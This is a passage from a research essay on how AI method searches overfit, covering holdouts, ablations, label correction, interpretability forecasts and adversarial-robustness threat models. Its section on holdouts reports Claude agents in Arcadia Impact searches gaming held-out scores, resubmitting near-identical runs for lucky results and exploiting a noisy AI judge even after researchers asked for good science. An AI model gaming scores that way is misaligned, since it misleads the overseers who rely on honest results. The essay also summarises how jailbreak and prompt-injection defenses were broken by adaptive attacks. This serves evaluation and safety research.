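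*cua-speedrun* (September 2026) searched for a representative set of 32 tasks. It validated each candidate method by fitting it to five of the six available models and measuring its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. Over 34 candidates, the validation error fell to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on an unseen seventh model ended about where it started, at 4 points.

The researchers conclude that the search overfitted the six models, and the validation error alone is good evidence for this. With 107 tasks, one more success raises a model's completion rate by 0.93 points, so a method with an average error of 0.01 points gets the total almost exactly right from fewer than a third of the tasks. Nobody should expect that accuracy for a new model. If a model completes half the tasks, its completion rate on 32 random tasks would be off by about 6 points on average. The agent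 had only twelve totals to match, two for each model, and about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the tasks.

All 34 far scores come from the seventh model. They are good evidence that the search didn't help with that model, but they count as only one test across models. By the interval given earlier for a single test, one failure is compatible with success on up to 79% of similar models.

A stronger test would run the search seven times and withhold a different model each time. If searching made no difference for new models, the error on the withheld model would rise about as often as it fell. If the searches were also independent, the error would fall in all seven less than 1% of the time. The searches would share most of their data, so the real figure would be somewhat higher, but seven results would still be much better evidence than one.

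### A better formula found early

Qin and colleagues (November 2026) describe a search in which the distant score fell. An agent built on the Kimi K3 model had to find a formula that predicts one quantity from many variables, given noisy training and development data. The hidden test included points both inside and outside the range of those data. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

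| Formula | Development R² | Hidden R² |
|---|---|---|
| Early: the sine of a product of two variables, with a few small corrections | 0.961 | 0.593 |
| Final: many more corrections, involving several other variables | 0.99979 | −1.354 |

The agent found the early formula after 7.3 minutes. It kept adding terms because each one improved the development score, and it promoted the final formula as soon as that score was nearly perfect. The early formula did better on the hidden test than any other formula the agent submitted.

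The hidden score is the average of the R² inside the range and the R² outside it. Even if the final formula had been perfect inside the range, its R² outside would have been about −3.7. Qin and colleagues attribute the failure to extrapolation. If the formula predicted new points inside the range well, it has a scope limit, like Hooke's law for an overstretched spring. If it failed on those points too, the search had overfitted. The average can't distinguish these cases, but separate scores for points inside and outside the range would.

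An agent built on GPT-5.6-Sol made a similar choice in a forecasting task with energy data. Within five minutes it had a model with an error of 0.453 on the development data and 0.545 on the hidden data. Further tuning reduced the development error to 0.417, but the chosen model's error on the hidden data was 1.049. The agent had followed good forecasting practice by testing its models on a later period than the one it trained them on, but the hidden period differed from both.

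Qin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often a search discards a better candidate. The study's averages don't show this either. Agents that remembered earlier tasks and agents that started afresh lost similar amounts by choosing the wrong final candidate, but that similarity doesn't show whether the losses were small or large.

### Audits along a leaderboard

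In the August study, Chen and colleagues also checked how a distant score changes with the development score, but they used a leaderboard instead of a timeline. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked all the methods that had improved the benchmarks without clearly damaging general abilities. They then chose four methods at different ranks and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits of each. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

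| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the top method by 6.6. For deception, the top method scored about 0.2 worse than the middle one, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.9. The method near the bottom made the model significantly more deceptive than no training at all, even though it improved the benchmark scores.

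Chen and colleagues call this "a question rather than a result" and offer three readings. The benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, so that raising the scores further no longer affects the audits. The small models may be as safe as they can get with half an hour of training. Or the returns may be log-linear, so that each doubling of the benchmark score brings the same improvement in the audit. Going from 5% to 40% of the headroom takes three doublings, but 40% to 80% takes only one, so steady returns would look as if they were leveling off.

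The second reading is more plausible for prompt injection, where the score of 2.1 could not fall much further before reaching the minimum of 1. The scale leaves the deception score of 5.7 much further to fall, though perhaps that model could not score much lower.

Two other searches in the same study, in which a judge approved only proposals it rated as surprising, support the first reading. For power seeking, the winner of this search closed 41% of the headroom, the same as the ordinary winner, but was far safer in the audits, so the ordinary winner had not reached the safest behavior possible for that model and training time. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher than the ordinary winner on the benchmarks (34% against 23%) but did worse in the audits. Each result comes from a single search on a failure not in the table, but in both cases the benchmark score was a poor guide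 to which of two good methods was safer.

In the leaderboard audits, distant scores rise and then level off as rank improves, but a method's rank doesn't show when the search produced it. A mid-ranked method may have come early in the search or been a failed experiment near the end. The audits therefore can't show whether stopping halfway would have produced an equally safe model. To find out, researchers would have to audit the methods that set new records, in the order they appeared. They would also need more than four methods, because one unusual method among four can change the shape of the curve.

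### How looking uses up a holdout

If researchers choose the 50th candidate because its far score was the highest, that score will be too high on average, like any winning score. The candidate may well be the best choice, but they need another far test to find out how good the method is.

Looking at the distant scores can also affect the next search. If a team sees that these scores stay flat, rewrites the agents' instructions and starts again, the distant held-out test has influenced the new search, even though no agent has seen a score from it.

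Agents that can see held-out scores may optimize them directly. In 2026 Arcadia Impact, an organization that works on AI alignment, ran searches with teams of four to six Claude agents. Each search lasted about 16 hours, and a shared leaderboard showed a held-out score for every submission. In one search, the agents had to teach a model bundles of linked concepts, such as the color red, dogs and triangles. One agent decided the public metric was uninformative and began optimizing the held-out score. Another decided the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping for a lucky result.

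The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge at first thought the search had gone well. But those agents were using the held-out score as a development score. Instructions may not prevent this. In another of Arcadia's searches, agents kept resubmitting almost the same text to exploit an AI judge's noisy grades. When the researchers asked them to do good science instead, the agents mostly kept trying to raise their scores.

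It is safer to keep the scores out of the agents' reach. Qin and colleagues scored every submission after the run ended. Hambardzumyan and colleagues computed test scores during the search but passed them neither to the agents nor to the program that chose which candidates to develop. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a search for ways to make AI agents more efficient, freezes a candidate before its held-out test. If the candidate fails, the researchers reject it and do not use the result to improve it.

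A team can still overfit to the holdout by running one search after another, because each new candidate is another chance to pass by luck.

A second holdout that nobody has used solves most of these problems. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) describes a search in which an agent kept or reversed each change according to its score on a fixed benchmark. The researchers treated that benchmark as part of the selection process, tested the winner once on separately generated data, and reported that score. The separate data was a near holdout, but a claim about distant settings needs a second far holdout, and setting aside half of the questions from the first may not be enough. If the first far holdout tests a method on one Llama model, results on new questions for the same model would still reflect that model's quirks, so the second should use another model family.

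The team should also decide in advance when the search will stop, for example after 150 candidates or after 30 in a row without a new best development score. Stopping when the far score peaks would also choose the winner by its far score. If the team needs to react to the far holdout during the search, seeing a yes-or-no answer instead of an exact score lets it consult the holdout more times before the search overfits to it.

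## Ablations that predict where a method will fail

Graded holdouts and tracked scores show where a gain disappeared, but only after the far tests have run. A team that knows why its method works can predict which tests the method will fail. Researchers usually learn why a method works through an ablation, which removes or disables one part to see what that part contributes. If most of the gain disappears without one component, the method probably depends on whatever that component needs, and researchers can often measure that in a new setting before training anything.

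### From an ablation to a forecast

1. On the development data, remove each component in turn and rerun the method, to find the component that carries most of the gain.
2. State what that component needs in order to work.
3. Measure this precondition in each new setting, without running the method there.
4. Write down where the method will succeed and where it will fail.
5. Run the far tests.
6. Compare the forecasts with those of a simple rule that ignores the mechanism.

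The last comparison matters because forecasts can look accurate just because most tests succeed. If a method works in seven of ten new settings, a rule that always forecasts success will be right seven times. A team that predicts three failures and gets two of them right will be right eight times overall, but someone picking three settings at random would do at least that well 18% of the time. The chance of picking all three failures at random is 1 in 120.

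In the August study's tests on hidden benchmarks, the leading method succeeded for all ten failures. Simply predicting success every time would have been perfectly accurate, so no theory about the mechanisms could have made better predictions. A useful set of far tests includes some that the method is expected to fail. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying AI models through their training, also recommends shifting the data in ways that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

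### How the EM posterior method corrects labels

The EM posterior method from the April study is a good case to work through because Wen and colleagues published its steps. The method first shows the strong model, before any training, each pair of chat replies six times, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. Each time, it records the model's margin, which is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives the two replies. The average of the six margins measures the model's preference, and their spread measures how stable that preference is.

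The method then estimates how often the weak teacher picks reply A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. Both rates can vary from pair to pair with the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the two models agree. Because the method has no access to correct answers, it chooses the rates that make the teacher's labels most probable, given the strong model's predictions.

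Bayes' rule combines the two sources. When the teacher has picked A,

odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × (chance the teacher picks A if A is better / chance it picks A if B is better)

If the strong model is 90% sure that B is better, its odds for A are 1/9. If the teacher is right 70% of the time whichever reply is better, the ratio in brackets is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.26 for A, or a probability of about 21%, so the corrected label favors B.

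The student trains on these corrected labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, recomputes the labels, and repeats the cycle once more. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximization (EM). After training, the student answers without the error estimates or label correction.

### Why poor predictions should break it

When the teacher and the strong model disagree about a pair, one of them is wrong, and the method can't determine which. It assumes the strong model's confidence is accurate and attributes the remaining disagreement to teacher error.

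A simplified version shows what follows. Let the teacher be right 70% of the time, let the strong model always be 90% sure of its choice, and let their errors be independent. If the teacher's accuracy were t, and the strong model deserved its confidence, the two would agree at a rate of

0.9t + 0.1(1 − t)

The method picks the value of t that matches the agreement it observes.

| | Strong model right 90% of the time | Strong model right 55% of the time |
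|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 66% | 52% |
| Teacher's accuracy, as inferred | 70% | 52.5% |
| Probability given to the strong model's choice when they disagree | 79% | 89% |
| How often that choice is right | 79% | 34% |
| Accuracy of the corrected labels | 90% | 55% |

When the strong model is overconfident, it agrees with the teacher less often, so the teacher looks almost worthless. The method then relies on the strong model more when it should rely on it less. In this simplified version, it favors the strong model's choice for every pair. The corrected labels are then exactly as accurate as the strong model's unaided choices, so correction makes the labels worse whenever those choices are less accurate than the teacher's labels.

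The real method softens uncertain labels and accounts for judgments that change with the wording, so unstable errors should do less damage than stable ones. Later rounds could increase the damage, though, because a student trained on bad labels then helps evaluate the teacher.

The method should have little effect if the strong model's predictions are too uncertain. If the strong model is only 52% sure of B and the teacher picks A, the probability of A is still about 68%, so the teacher's label stands. If most predictions are like this, the method would change few labels. For the method to help, the strong model needs to be confident, and more accurate than the teacher where it is confident, because confident mistakes should make performance worse.

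This fits both April failures fairly well. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the margins were too weak to correct many labels, and the change was within noise. The other failure involved an unnamed method, probably EM posterior, that relied on the strong model's predictions. It worked on math, but Anthropic says it "made matters worse" on code, which suggests that the strong model made confident mistakes there. Wen and colleagues say only that the predictions were much weaker on code, which could mean less accurate or less decisive.

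However, the team gave this explanation after seeing the result, and any derivation written now has the same weakness. The team had measured how well the untrained strong model did on chat, math and code as a baseline. With those figures, it could have set the margins to zero on chat to check that they produced the gain, compared the strong model's accuracy with the teacher's on math and code, and written down a forecast for each beforehand.

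The explanation can still make forecasts about other methods from the same search, because they need different things.

| Method | PGR on chat | What it uses to judge the teacher's labels | What it probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | A contrast in the strong model's activations, found without labels | The right answer is the most prominent contrast |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The strong model's unaided choices | Those choices are decisive and beat the teacher's |
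| Overlap density | 0.75 | The labels of examples the strong model represents similarly | Similar examples have the same right answer |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The teacher's own confidence | The teacher's confident labels are more accurate |

The MDL curriculum trains on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident in, then on all of them. It doesn't use the strong model's unaided choices. If poor unaided choices caused the failure on code, and the teacher's confidence is still informative there, this method should beat EM posterior on code even though it lost on chat. Greater difficulty alone would not easily explain that reversal.

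### Degrading and restoring the precondition

Forecasts across existing datasets are only correlational, since math and code differ in many ways besides the quality of the strong model's predictions. To test this precondition directly, researchers can degrade the predictions in the home domain and see whether the method fails there, then restore their quality in the far domain and see whether the method recovers.

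In a constructed example, the teacher is 65% accurate on both tasks, and the strong model's unaided choices are 80% accurate on chat and 58% on code. The researchers reverse the margins on a random 37% of the chat examples, which lowers chat accuracy to 58%. On code, they correct about half of the wrong choices, which raises accuracy to 80%. The table shows the resulting PGRs.

| | Choices 80% accurate | Choices 58% accurate |
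|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.78 (original) | −0.05 (degraded) |
| Code | 0.70 (restored) | −0.15 (original) |

Changing the quality of the choices moves the PGR by more than 0.8 on either task, while changing the task moves it by about 0.1, so the precondition explains nearly all of the failure.

If degraded chat had stayed at 0.75, the method would not have needed good choices. If degraded chat had fallen to −0.05 but restored code had reached only 0.05, good choices would have been necessary, but code would also have lacked something else. The researchers could also degrade the choices in steps. According to the simplified derivation, the method should start to do harm near 65%, where the strong model becomes less accurate than the teacher. That forecast is much easier to prove wrong than "worse predictions lead to worse results".

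Both manipulations have flaws. Random errors are easier for a student to average out than the systematic ones a real model makes, so it would be more realistic to take the degraded choices from a smaller model. Correcting choices on code uses the right answers, which would help almost any method that sees them. As a control, the researchers should train a student directly on the corrected choices. If it also reaches 0.70, EM adds nothing. Letting the strong model reason before it chooses would avoid leaking the right answers, if reasoning improves its accuracy enough.

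Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a degradation experiment in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied ways to get correct answers from a model without labels, including contrast-consistent search (CCS), which the April search's 0.93 method also uses. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its opposite get opposite values. The direction it finds may represent truth or any other property that separates the two.

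The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong. They added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair: a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with it, extra punctuation, or a different tense. The feature carried no information about which solution was right, so a method that had found the truth should have ignored it. A character's agreement stood out most to the model, followed by extra punctuation and then tense. Accuracy fell for the features that stood out most, as the proposed precondition implies.

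They also used political statements labeled for both truth and political leaning. Most methods did well on the leaning and badly on the truth. The statements were the same in both cases, but checking a politician's claim may be harder for a small model than guessing the party, so this comparison is weaker than the one with math problems.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers designed a task that they expected their label-free method to fail. They counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than one that didn't, but asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing. This was easy to predict, since nothing in the task revealed the preference and every label-free method would have failed. A natural follow-up would have been to tell the model that the reader loves poems about the sun and check whether the method then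 worked.

### Forecasts from a model's internals

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have tested whether measurements on familiar data can predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar data. This differs from predicting whether a training method will transfer, but it raises the same problems with baselines and ablations.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. The far test used strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but their answers on the far test varied widely from model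 to model.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier symbols to use. Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for heads that consistently distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the far test. Of those that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%.

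Li and colleagues initially got better results with a simple baseline that predicted each model's rule from its number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training setting). They used AUC to score how well each predictor ranked the nesting models above the others, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with an unseen combination of settings |
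|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The settings were good predictors only when the researchers had already seen how similar models behaved. A team that compared its mechanism with a baseline only on near tests could therefore reject a useful mechanism.

When Li and colleagues ablated the models' attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the far strings often changed a lot. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Disabling some of the heads that predicted nesting made the models follow the rule more closely, so those heads were not causing the models to follow it.

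A sign that a method will fail is enough for a team that only wants to know where to use it. A team that wants to repair the method in a new setting needs to know the cause, because adding more heads of the kind that opposed nesting would presumably have made the failure worse. Unlike a forecast alone, degrade-and-restore experiments can distinguish a sign from a cause.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that causes were the better predictors of whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. The best technique, counterfactual simulation, copies the part of the model's internal state that should hold a key intermediate result into the model's processing of other questions it had answered correctly. If those answers change as they should, the model has probably computed the intermediate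 result correctly.

One task was to judge whether a price fell within a given range, and the far version replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol. The figures are again AUCs, this time for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

| Predictor | Original questions | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the question's last token | 0.96 | 0.63 |
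| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best predictor before the change but did little better than guessing after it. Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation did best on eight and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier techniques. But it requires a known mechanism. On the original questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test for which Huang and colleagues knew only part of the mechanism, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

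The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a component can predict behavior without causing it, and Huang and colleagues show that, on their tasks, the components that did cause it were more reliable predictors. Both results are reasons for a team searching for a method to treat ablations in the setting where the method was developed as a source of hypotheses. A component that seems useless there may be essential elsewhere, so the team should repeat the ablation in at least one distant setting before ruling the component out.

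### Components that work only together

Removing one component at a time can hide the importance of components that substitute for each other. If two components detect the same labeling errors, removing either one may lower the score by 2 points, while removing both may lower it by 40. Other components are useful only in combination.

In a possible example from the August study, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy but restricted what the agents could propose. Some runs allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Another run added a KL term, which trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself.

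| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data, unaltered | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning plus a KL term, any data | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data. They suggest that data generated by the model itself may help only when combined with an objective that makes use of it, which would be an interaction between data and objective. To test this, they would need a fifth run with the KL term and only public data. They also ran each condition only once, and when they repeated searches in a related experiment, the scores varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure.

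This objective ablation differs from removing a part of a finished method because the agents could search for a way around each restriction. It also compares only development scores. The researchers did not test the restricted winners on the hidden benchmark or in Petri audits, and they say the comparison covers "search ceilings rather than generalization". The gains from the KL term may transfer, or they may be specific to the scored benchmarks. Testing the four winners on the hidden benchmark would be an easy first step toward finding out.

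The method that won the unrestricted search suggests a better forecast. It steers a copy of the model by pushing its internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trains the model to imitate that copy. The training depends on the copy being less sycophantic than the original, so before using the method on a new model, researchers could steer that model and ask it a few hundred questions. If steering doesn't reduce sycophancy, they should forecast that the training won't either.

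### A plausible mechanism for any result

An AI agent can write a convincing explanation within seconds of why a method worked or why it failed. In the August study, each agent wrote a short paper before training so that, according to Chen and colleagues, "a finding cannot be rationalized after the fact". The paper gave the motivation for the method, at least five references, the training objective as an equation, the data and the settings. The system froze the paper before any result existed and published the same text with the score. One monitor checked the code, and a second rejected papers that left out an important detail or described something the code didn't do.

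This prevents an agent from changing its explanation, but the explanation can still be wrong. Each search produced dozens or hundreds of frozen papers, nearly all with a reasonable mechanism, and one of them had to get the best score. That score is therefore weak evidence for the winning paper's mechanism.

The papers also explain what a method should achieve more clearly than where it should fail. In one that Chen and colleagues reproduce, an agent proposes to train a model to keep its answer when a user pushes back and expects the effect to transfer to new questions under pressure. The agent names no setting in which the method should fail, and none of the required sections calls for one. Oddly, the agents' shared literature survey included the question of when each earlier method would or would not help.

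The winning paper for deception shows what such a forecast could look like. Its method trains the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the prompt is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements and continue from true ones. The agent claimed that this makes the model respond to truth itself. But the planted statements came from short lists of capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents, so the model may have learned something about those lists instead.

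Both accounts can explain the high score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar case from machine translation, in which a model might be using gender directly or using profession as a proxy for it. Both readings held up when researchers repeated the analysis, and only their predictions for new kinds of data could separate them. For the deception method, the new data could be false statements about history and sport. If the model responds to truth, it should correct false statements about facts it can recall and fail on the others, but if it has learned only the lists, it should miss even obvious falsehoods. An agent could write both predictions into its paper before training, along with the number of these facts the untrained model can already recall.

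## Threat models in adversarial robustness

Researchers who develop defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, have learned to state the conditions under which each defense should hold. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino et al., 2023) reproduces a well-known case in which a little added noise changed a classifier's answer for a photo from "panda" to "gibbon". Many published defenses failed when other people tested them, and each failure raised the question of whether the defense was bad or the testers had gone beyond what its developers claimed.

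### Goal, knowledge and limits

Researchers in adversarial robustness address this problem by specifying a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want to cause any mistake or one particular mistake. For a malware detector, the mistake that matters is usually classifying a harmful program as harmless.

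Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

A threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities because an unrestricted attacker could swap a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog. For images, the usual limit is a maximum change to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 allows a change of about 8 levels out of 256. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within this limit by subtracting the original from it.

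Without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues argue, a defense is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If a team claims only that its classifier resists "small changes", it can call any damaging change large. With an exact limit, the claim becomes a number:

accuracy under attack = share of test images that the model classifies correctly after every allowed change

Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure, so random testing estimates it badly. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may find one by looking for it.

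### Beaten inside the limits or outside them

Suppose a defense claims to resist changes of up to size 1.5 on some scale. A damaging change of size 1.2 would prove the claim false. A damaging change that is measured on a different scale and that the claim doesn't cover would only show a limit of the defense's scope. Carlini and colleagues call finding such a change useful research but "not a break of the defense".

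Aleksander Madry's research group trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and held a competition to test it. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the per-pixel limit and fooled the classifier with images that still looked almost unaltered. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote that the defense "overfits" on the per-pixel measure. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) called the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the model did what it was trained to do.

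Tramèr and Boneh trained digit classifiers against attackers with three different limits. The first let each pixel change by at most 0.3, the second let the changes add up to at most 10 across the whole image, and the third (Euclidean) capped the square root of the sum of the squared changes at 2. Turning four black pixels white obeys the second and third limits but breaks the first. Brightening every black pixel by 0.3 obeys only the first. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

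| Trained against | Unaltered images | Per-pixel limit | Total limit | Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Per-pixel changes | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Total changes | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| Euclidean changes | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| The worst of the three for each image | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |

Training against changes with a per-pixel limit raised accuracy under that limit from 0% to 91.1%, but gave almost no protection under the other two limits. The 91.1% was measured on test images that the model had not trained on, so this isn't search overfitting.

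The model's first layer explains the limit of the defense. Most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white, and the layer had learned to mostly ignore brightness below 0.3. Changing a black pixel by 0.3 therefore has little effect, but changing it by 1.0 has a noticeable one. This limit follows from how the defense works, and anyone can check it without running the model.

A weak test can make a defense's scope look wider than it is. Under the Euclidean limit, the per-pixel model was 78% accurate against one standard attack but 14% accurate against another attack. The first result alone might have suggested that the model's protection extended to this limit.

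Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple artificial task, no classifier can resist both attackers with a limit on the change to each pixel and attackers with a limit on the total change. The task has one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. An attacker with a per-pixel limit can shift all the weak clues slightly, so that together they indicate the wrong answer, but can't reverse the strong one. An attacker with a total limit can reverse the strong clue but can't shift all the weak ones without exceeding the limit.

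If the first attacker reverses the weak clues in an example of class A, and the second reverses the strong clue in an example of class B, both examples end up with a strong clue pointing to A and weak clues pointing to B. A classifier can't distinguish them, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Its accuracies against the two attackers can therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better overall than guessing.

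Robustness to both kinds of change is easier to achieve on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos, a model trained only against changes limited per pixel was 71.0% accurate against them and 16.4% accurate against changes limited in total size. A model trained against both scored 65.7% and 62.5%. Most of the first model's weakness therefore came from how it was trained, and another team could remove it with a modest loss of accuracy against per-pixel changes.

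Protection against two kinds of change doesn't guarantee protection against a mixture of the two. One digit classifier, trained against both per-pixel changes and small rotations and shifts, was 83.8% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.6%.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) write that robust models often "overfit to a specific attack budget", meaning a particular size of change to the input. They trained one model on a range of sizes, and it did at least as well as a set of models that each specialized in one size. It also resisted attacks of sizes it had not been trained on. Both results suggest that the specialized models had a limited scope that broader training could widen.

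### The record inside stated threat models

Defenses have often failed under the conditions they claimed to withstand. Three studies tested 34 of them.

| Study | Defenses tested | Claims that held |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | 9 for image classifiers | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13, mostly for image classifiers | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 for language models | 0 |

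In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers from one leading conference, each under its own threat model. They completely defeated six defenses and partly defeated a seventh. Madry's approach was one of the two that held, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a per-pixel limit of 0.031. The other had only 15% accuracy under about half that limit, but it counted as holding because its makers had claimed just 16%.

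Researchers responded by testing their defenses against attacks designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defenses that the paper examined still did substantially worse than claimed, and most were no better than having no defense.

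In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's method of evaluation but assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results would not refute a claim that a defense only makes attacks require more computation, though the researchers argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

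These samples don't show what share of all defenses fail. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, although they chose them before they knew the results and reported every result. But limited scope can't explain the failures in at least the first two studies, because the attackers stayed within the limits the defenders had set.

The failures resemble overfitting to a small development set. The defenders had usually tested against a few attacks, often ones designed to beat earlier defenses, and the protection disappeared when someone tried others. However, search overfitting means that a gain disappears on a fresh random draw, whereas a skilled attacker looks for the worst case. A defense could withstand a thousand randomly chosen attacks and still fail against one designed to break it.

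Exact limits also let some defenders prove their claims. A certified defense includes a proof that no allowed change to a given image will alter the model's answer, so a cleverer attacker can't overturn the result. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs typically cover a specific set of images and guarantee nothing about others.

### Limits chosen for convenience

Even a precise threat model may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, but did not find one.

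In the best-known example, many papers warned that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars would misread it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Similarly, people who stream pirated boxing matches can crop the picture heavily to avoid detection, because their viewers don't mind.

The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of handwritten digits, without limiting the size of the change. People could still read the digits easily, but the accuracy of Madry's classifier fell to zero.

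Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual limits on an attacker's changes are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well. They defend using these limits because they give researchers a well-defined problem on which to make progress. They also argue that a model that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Mangal and colleagues likewise call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement, and add that nobody can formalize the alternative, a limit based on whether two images mean the same thing.

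Ian Goodfellow, who helped to start this line of research, is an author of both the criticism and Carlini's reply. In a separate passage of the paper with Gilmer, he argues that researchers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attacks are likely. If a fraction p of inputs come from attackers, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy under attack

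In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, training a model against attacks that limit the change to each pixel lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 95.7% to 92.0% and raised its accuracy under those attacks from 0 to 71.0%. The defended model is therefore more accurate overall if more than about 5% of inputs are such attacks. Under attacks that instead limit the total change across all pixels, its accuracy is only 16.4%, so the defense improves overall accuracy only if these attacks make up more than about 18% of inputs.

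The replies justify small-change limits as a research problem, but they don't show that a defense built for those limits makes any real system safer. Gilmer and colleagues are right that showing this requires a separate argument about a particular system and its likely attackers. Without that argument, a claim can be precise and true but have little use, much like the April study's shortcut of grading math solutions by counting answers.

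### What carries over to safety methods

The lesson applies directly to safety methods that face real attackers. In the August study, agents trained models to resist prompt injection and jailbreaks, but the benchmarks used fixed sets of questions. Three of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues defeated also worked by training a model on known kinds of attack. The August scores are good evidence about attacks like those in the benchmarks, but weak evidence about attackers who study the trained model and adapt.

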